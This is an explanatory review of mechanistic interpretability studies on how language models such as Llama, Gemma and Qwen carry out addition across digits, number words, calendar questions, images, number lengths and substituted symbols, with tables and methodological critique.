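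Models can also use an abstract order of numbers. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) found that GPT-2 small uses several of the same attention heads to continue sequences of digits, number words and months. Removing one of these heads, in layer 4, lowered performance by about a third for both digits and number words. Counting to the next number is much simpler than adding, so this is stronger evidence that models read digits and number words the same way than that they add them the same way.

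The model probably uses some different neurons to write an answer in digits than in words. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that when Llama-3 filled in the missing number in prompts such as "8=5+", its intermediate predictions gave the digit and the English word similar probabilities until around layer 25, after which the digit became more likely. If the model also selects the form of its answer this late in sums, some late neurons will favour "66" and others "sixty", even if the addition itself is identical. De Varda and colleagues' circuits combine all layers, so they may include many such neurons.

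How the answer is split into tokens could lower the overlap further. Llama writes 66 as one token, so it must compute both digits at the answer position. In words, it can write "sixty" first and compute the "six" at a later position. Neurons that determine the units digit would then matter at the answer position when the answer is in digits, but not when it is in words. In models that write one digit at a time, such as Qwen, both forms begin with the leading part of the answer. Comparing the overlap in these two kinds of model would show how much tokenization affects it.

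### The effect of language

The models that de Varda and colleagues tested had more difficulty when numbers were written as Spanish or Italian words. The results do not show whether the number words or the rest of the prompt caused the difficulty.

Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, changed the language of whole GSM8K problems, whose numbers mostly appear in digits. In three models, they looked for the parameters that were important for mathematics but not for general reading tasks in each of four languages: English, German, French and Hindi. The sets for different languages overlapped most in the middle layers, and well above chance in all but the first and last few layers. English and Hindi overlapped less than French and German.

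English also had the largest set of mathematical parameters, which lowers its overlap with other languages. If one set has 200 members and the other has 100, the Jaccard index can't exceed 0.5, even if the larger set contains the whole smaller one. Strengthening the selected parameters mainly corrected arithmetic errors and left the model's reasoning largely unchanged. But the researchers chose the parameters by the size of each weight and its input rather than by their effect on the answer, so the overlaps are weaker evidence about calculation than the patching results.

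Even changing the script of the digits can cause failures. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tests English prompts in which only the digits are in another script. Models did well when the entire prompt was in a language that uses that script, but they improved most when told which ordinary digit each symbol stands for. This doesn't tell them how to calculate, so they must have had trouble reading the numbers. They could have the same trouble with Italian number words, although accuracy alone can't show it.

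### Whether low overlap causes the failures

De Varda and colleagues describe the model's failure to add numbers written as words as a failure of the digit circuit to transfer. This could mean that the model adds badly because it doesn't use the neurons that add well. But the low overlap between the circuits could also be a result of the errors. If the model misreads an operand or guesses, different neurons will determine its answer, and a circuit averaged over many such answers will look unlike the digit circuit.

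Two further analyses of Llama-3.1-8B address the fact that the original digit circuit came almost entirely from correct answers, while the circuits for words came mostly from wrong ones. De Varda and colleagues generated 20,000 new problems and drew 1,600 correct and 400 wrong answers for each format. They then found three versions of the digit circuit and measured how well loading on each predicted correctness in words:

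| Digit circuit found on | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 answers | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| The 1,600 correct answers | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| The 400 wrong answers | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The circuit behind wrong answers in digits predicts almost nothing about success in words. This may be partly because of the smaller sample, since averages over 400 problems are noisier than averages over 1,600. But the results fit the idea that the model uses certain neurons when it adds correctly, whatever the format, and works differently when it fails, even in digits.

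In the other analysis, De Varda and colleagues found a circuit for each of the four formats. With accuracy fixed at 80 per cent, every circuit predicted success in every format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. Even circuits found on number words predicted which sums the model would solve in digits (0.26 to 0.28). The digit circuit is therefore useful mainly because models succeed so often in digits. They take this as a sign that models use a shared arithmetic circuit for all four formats, to different degrees.

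These analyses make it less likely that the model has a separate way of adding in Italian, but they cover only the correlations, not the overlaps. If the overlap between the digit and Italian circuits rose well above 0.069 when both circuits came from correct answers, much of their apparent difference would be due to the model failing to add correctly.

Problem difficulty may also affect the correlations. Half of the problems have two numbers and half have three, and some require a carry. A two-number sum without a carry might produce both a high loading and a correct answer simply because it is easy. The classifiers and uncertainty measures probably capture some of this, but the published comparison does not control for how many numbers are added or whether there is a carry. Calculating the correlations separately for each type of problem would control for both.

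Kisako and colleagues' results are also evidence against a simple causal account. In Qwen3-4B, the circuit for digits scores almost as well on number words as the circuit for number words (0.58 and 0.60), although the model is 32 percentage points less accurate on number words than on digits. A model can therefore be much less accurate on number words even when the connections that favour the right answer still work in both forms.

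To test whether underuse of the digit circuit causes failures, an experimenter would have to increase its use on a failed problem without supplying the answer. The experimenter could record the circuit's values on several word-form problems that the model solved correctly and that have different answers from the failed one, then insert the average of those values into the failed run. If that often produced the right sum, underuse of the circuit would be a cause of the failure. If it didn't, the experimenter could then replace only the operand values at the answer position, before the model computes the sum, with those from the same problem written in digits. A correct answer after that would point to a problem in reading the number words.

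## How far the shared mechanism reaches beyond rewording

A mechanism for addition can work for any wording of a sum without working for all numbers, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a model could store the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and look them up using the same internal code for numbers in symbols, questions and word problems. Wording would make no difference, but the model could not answer 347 + 231. Another model might have a correct procedure for adding numbers of any length but use it only when the sum is written with a plus sign.

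Most of the experiments on wording used fairly small numbers, so they provide little evidence about whether the mechanism works for all numbers. Other studies test tasks that nobody would write as a sum, or longer numbers and unfamiliar symbols. In each case, the model may reuse the computation or only its way of representing numbers. Two tasks in a language model could share a representation without sharing a computation, just as two computer programs can store whole numbers in the same format without sharing any code.

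### Addition in text that contains no sum

"What month is six months after August?" has no plus sign or digits, and its answer is not a number. *Arithmetic in the Wild* examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. The experiments indicate that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It could in principle start at August and move six places round a ring instead, since earlier research had found that its vectors for the months form one.

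The model answers every question correctly when the sum is 12 or less, as in three months after June. When the sum is larger, as in three months after November, its accuracy is only 55 per cent. Moving round a ring would be equally easy in both cases, so the mistakes suggest that the model uses another method.

To find where the addition happens, the researchers looked for a few directions in the vector at the answer position that together hold one piece of information, such as the starting month. They trained the directions, leaving the model unchanged, until swapping the vector's components along them between two prompts changed the answer as predicted. Just before the MLP of layer 18, eight directions were enough to swap the starting month in 93 per cent of test pairs, and another eight swapped the number of months in 98 per cent. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting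 month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the resulting month instead. The same layer stood out for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as "6+8=". A ring of months appears at the answer position only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has combined its inputs.

If the model holds a plain sum at layer 18, it should be able to use that sum in another task. The researchers copied the relevant components from "6+8=" into month questions, where a sum of 14 should give February. The model then gave the predicted month about as often as it answers month questions correctly without intervention, and the success rate was at least 40 per cent for weekdays and hours too. They also copied components from "six months after August" into a sum, which should give 14. The model gave the predicted sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high,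 such as 114, and it never answered with a month. Copying from two month questions that both have the answer March gave 3 or 15, depending on what the numbers in the original question added up to.

Copying also exposed the source of some errors. The model gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. Yet the state copied from such questions still produced the right sum, 30 in this example, in 63 per cent of the interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the result into a month.

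Because the researchers trained the directions on each task separately, nothing in the training pushed a month question to yield 14. The swaps are therefore good evidence that the tasks represent the sum in the same way. The evidence for a shared computation comes from the neurons. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, write strongly into the directions that hold the result of an ordinary sum. The neurons that do so for months, weekdays and hours all belong to this group, apart from one neuron for hours. The researchers then set the 28 neurons to zero, and in a separate test set all the other neurons in the layer to zero:

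| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 left in layer 18 | The 28 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |

The three calendar and clock tasks cover one full cycle, for example up to 12 months. Removing these 28 neurons does much more harm than removing over 14,000 others, so disturbing the layer does not by itself explain the damage. The 28 neurons also respond to the same patterns in each task. For example, a neuron that is active for seven months after June is active in the same way for seven hours after 06:00.

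The study also tests rewording directly, with two new phrasings for each of the three tasks. Asking for the month of a birthday instead of "six months after August" lowered the model's accuracy from 81 to 51 per cent, and asking about a pregnant woman's due date lowered it to 19 per cent. Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy further in all six new phrasings. Keeping only those neurons in the layer preserved at least nine tenths of the model's accuracy in five of the six. In the sixth, a question about the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39 to 20 per cent. Wording therefore strongly affects whether the model succeeds, but most of that effect seems to arise outside this part of layer 18.

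In all these questions the amount to add is a number word, such as "six", while the ordinary sums use digits. The result therefore also suggests that Llama can use the same neurons for digits and number words, at least when the numbers are small and the answer is not a number word.

### How the neurons combine two numbers

The helix account left open how the model multiplies a value from one operand by a value from the other. Llama's neurons have a structure that could do this. Each has two input patterns, g and u, and its activation is a product:

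activation = SiLU(x · g) × (x · u)

Here x is the current vector and SiLU is a simple nonlinear function. In one neuron, the part with g responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00. The part with u responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five, such as six or eleven. The neuron multiplies the two parts together. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs between g and u in this way.

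Each group of neurons has a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron in a group adds an arrow to the residual stream, and together the arrows point to the right position on that group's dial. For example, four hours after 18:00 is 22:00, so the group with period 5 points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 lowered the model's probability for the right answer and raised it for neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

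This comes closer to isolating the addition on the dials than the earlier work on GPT-J did. But in ordinary sums, all 28 neurons read both operands through both patterns, so the division into two factors is visible only in the other tasks. The researchers present the multiplication as a hypothesis.

Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, calls the mechanism a general-purpose "addition module" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. It suggests that training pushes a model with limited parameters to reuse them for related tasks. In the main causal demonstration, the researchers change the positions on the dials while the model answers a question about months, and the answer changes to the month for the new sum. But they had to make the dials ten times their natural size to get this effect, and for this reason Goodfire acknowledges in a footnote that its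 story is "compelling, but incomplete". The intervention also works better on average than on single prompts, and it largely fails for "three months after January".

The researchers don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days of the week. Sums copied from weekday questions came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1, but moving the dials worked best when the researchers counted Saturday as 0. They also don't explain how the model converts 14 to February, and they tested only one model and only questions that count forward.

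Anthropic's researchers reported a similar reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which is part of the exact path for 36 + 59, was also active in text where no sum appears. In one example, the model had to supply the year in a journal citation from the volume number. If a journal's first volume came out in 1960, the year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 belongs to 1995. The model reuses a step of the calculation here, because the feature represents a pair of final digits to add and not a single number.

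*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* matched Llama neurons, including one in layer 28 for the tens digit of the sum, to such features. These neurons came from a search on 10,000 explicit additions, so the match doesn't show that they are also active in citations.

### A number code for text and images

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model represents 52 the same way whether it comes from 17 + 35 or 91 − 39, and whether the calculation is shown as text or as a picture. They used Gemma4-12B-it, a 48-layer Google model that accepts both text and images, and chose only calculations with answers between 0 and 99. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they trained 22 directions at layer 43, at the last position before the answer, so that swapping the components along these directions between two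 problems swaps their answers.

They then used the directions from one combination on another and scored them on a scale from 0, for random directions, to 1, for directions trained on the second combination. Directions transferred between addition and subtraction, within text or within images, scored 0.77. Directions transferred between text and images, with the same operation, scored only 0.53. When they first rotated and rescaled the changes from one form to fit the other, this score rose to 0.91 on calculations not used for the fit. A random rotation did not help. The relative distances between numbers are thus much the same in both forms, but they lie along different axes, and the distances for images are about a third smaller.

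The rotation matters to whether the mechanism is shared because a neuron's input pattern is fixed. A neuron that responds to results near 52 in the code for text would respond differently to a rotated code, so partly different neurons could read and write the same arrangement of numbers.

The experiment also doesn't show how the model arrived at 52. By layer 43 the model has already formed the result, and the same arrangement appeared when Juan and colleagues merely asked it to repeat a number. The study shows that the model reuses a representation, but doesn't establish that it reuses the calculation. The prompts also had only one wording, in which the expression, given in the text or in the picture, followed an instruction to output only a number.

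One of its findings does help with comparisons between wordings. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time. The researchers separated the 22 directions into 9 that determine the digit the model is about to write and 13 that have almost no effect on it. They took the 9 from a calculation whose result was 52 and the 13 from one whose result was 57, and put both into a third calculation. In 69 per cent of such trials the model wrote the equivalent of 57, compared with 9 per cent when the 13 came from an unrelated number. It had evidently computed the units digit before it wrote the tens digit. Neurons that determine the units digit can therefore matter at the answer position even in a model that writes that digit later. This makes it less likely that splitting answers into several tokens explains the low overlap between digits and number words.

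The dials that Llama uses also seem less important in Gemma. When Juan and colleagues kept only the 11 directions most closely aligned with the dials, they recovered about 84 per cent of the full effect in Llama-3.1-8B but 23 per cent in Gemma. Moving the dials directly produced the intended number in 52 per cent of cases in Llama and hardly more often than chance in Gemma. The main results on text and images held in a second model, Ministral-3-14B, but other model families may not have a close counterpart to Llama's addition module.

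### Numbers of different lengths

Testing whether a mechanism works for all numbers means changing the numbers while keeping the wording the same. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) did this in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* with Gemma-2-2B, whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. They gave the model sums written in symbols, with each number one to eight digits long, and tested all 64 combinations of lengths. Each sum followed two solved examples with the same lengths. For each combination, they used activation patching to measure the effect of every attention head, then compared the results across combinations.

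The heads that mattered fell into three groups according to how the lengths of the two numbers relate: one for sums of two numbers of equal length, one for sums with a one-digit number, and one for the remaining sums. They summarise the outcome as a difference between four-digit and eight-digit addition, but this doesn't match their results, because adding two four-digit numbers and adding two eight-digit numbers both belong to the equal-length group.

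Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, repeated the comparison with about 79,000 connections in place of the heads. He ranked the connections by importance for each of the 64 combinations and linked two combinations if their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. This produced roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same length;
- the lengths differ by one digit;
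- the first number is longer;
- the second number is longer;
- the second number has a single digit.

The number of families depends on the cut-off, since at 0.4 all 64 combinations form a single family. A separate method of mapping the rankings without a cut-off showed similar groups.

Accuracy follows some of these divisions. The model solved 67 per cent of sums of two six-digit numbers but only 22 per cent when the second number had seven digits. It solved 70 per cent when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, and 47 per cent when the order was reversed. A procedure that treated the two numbers alike should be equally accurate in either order. But accuracy also differs greatly within a family. It was 85 per cent for two four-digit numbers and 22 per cent for two eight-digit numbers.

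Sun argues that Gemma has not learned addition as a single rule, but the difference could also lie in how the model brings the digits together. When both numbers have four digits, each digit is always the same distance from its partner in the other number. In 4213 + 87, the model has to match the 8 with the 1, and the distance between partners depends on how long the numbers are. That would require different attention heads even if the same neurons then added each pair of digits. The 2024 study could not have found a difference in those neurons because Sun, Sun and Shepard patched only attention heads. They assumed that MLPs mainly retrieve facts, whereas most other work attributes the calculation to the MLPs. The 2025 study includes the MLPs but treats each one as a single block rather than examining its neurons.

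In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three have many different connections, yet each works on the other's prompts. This is another reason to treat the different rankings in Gemma as weak evidence of different computations. Sun accepts that two different circuits could carry out the same procedure, but replies that a model with duplicates of one procedure would be expected to generalise less well. That may be true, but it concerns how efficiently the model has learned and doesn't show that the computations differ.

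### Arbitrary symbols in place of digits

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested only how models behave. Their sums ran up to 20 digits, and the models could write out their steps. In one test, letters replaced the digits, such as u for 0, d for 1 and a for 2. The prompt gave a complete table of one-symbol sums, instructions for adding in columns and two worked examples.

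| Model | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 0.6% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap between Gemini and the others shows how quickly such scores can change. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

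Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns in familiar digits instead of applying a rule. The test can't rule out other explanations, because a model has to look up each pair of symbols, track carries and avoid mistakes over as many as 20 columns. Length clearly contributes to the failures, since in one experiment Qwen2.5-7B solved 55 per cent of the symbolic sums with one to three digits and 0.4 per cent of those with 18 to 20. If Llama's addition neurons never receive the values of u, d and a, the result isn't evidence about how those neurons work.

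In a variant of the test, the researchers kept the ordinary digits but gave them new values, so that 0 might stand for 1. Qwen's accuracy on the shortest sums dropped from 55 to 1.3 per cent. It did better with the letters, although they were less familiar. One explanation is that digits activate the usual number code even when the prompt has redefined them, so the model adds the wrong numbers. Training in one notation also didn't carry over to the other. After training on sums in digits, Qwen solved 97 per cent of them and none in symbols. After training on sums in symbols, it solved 31 per cent of those and could no longer solve any in digits.

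Another test measures how often a model gets A + B right but B + A wrong. With randomness in the output switched off, Qwen2.5-7B did this on 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or 15 per cent. The model gets 83 per cent of sums right overall, so if its errors on the two orders were unrelated, this would happen in 0.83 × 0.17, or 14 per cent, of pairs. The same calculation gives 25 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and the study found 27. A person who adds in columns and sometimes slips would also produce such failures. The gap in accuracy that Sun found between the two orders is better evidence that order matters, because unrelated slips would lower accuracy equally in both.

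The researchers also put the numbers into short stories. Accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B, by number of digits, was:

| Digits in each number | Plain sum | Story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 91.4% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 86.6% |
| 14 | 75.8% | 83.4% |
| 19 | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| 20 | 57.7% | 68.0% |

Length affects accuracy much more than wording does, and in both columns accuracy dips at 19 digits and recovers at 20. Whatever Qwen does here works in either wording but becomes unreliable for long numbers in both. The imaginary table of stored sums was meant to illustrate this combination, although we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model used the same internal steps for both wordings.

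### An adder or a set of detectors

Shared neurons could be part of a procedure that adds any two numbers in its range, or they could be detectors that each respond to certain sums. Either would explain why the wording makes little difference to them. Li and Subramani provide a reason to take the detectors seriously. They measured how consistently the circuits for individual examples of a task contain the same parts. For addition, the score was only 4 per cent with neurons. Detectors would give a low score, because different sums activate different ones. The score rose to 41 per cent with latents, which are learned features that can combine the activity of many neurons. This suggests that many sums also have something in common that a list of single neurons doesn't capture.

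The 28 neurons in Llama partly fit both descriptions, a collection of heuristics and an adder. Alone, a neuron with period 2 detects whether a result is odd or even. But the groups cover every position in their periods, so the model needs no separate rule for each pair of numbers, and in that respect they are more like an adder. The experiments used operands up to 100, and when only these 28 neurons were left in the layer, most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* takes this as a sign that the search missed neurons with longer periods. The answers that were exactly 100 too high also fit this explanation, because their last two digits were right and the hundreds were wrong.

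Of the three views, this evidence best fits the one in which the tasks share a calculation but the model reads their inputs separately. In a month question, the number of months reaches the answer position by layer 15, but the starting month seems to arrive only in layer 18, later than the operands of an ordinary sum. The model then needs extra layers to turn the result into a month. The tasks share only the middle of the process, which doesn't fit the view that one mechanism does everything from the prompt to the answer.

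The Gemma results are the strongest evidence here that one name covers several mechanisms, but those mechanisms differ by the lengths of the numbers being added, and all the prompts used the same wording. Number length could also distort a comparison of wordings. If the symbolic prompts contained mostly numbers of equal length and the word problems did not, their circuits would differ even in a model that ignored wording.
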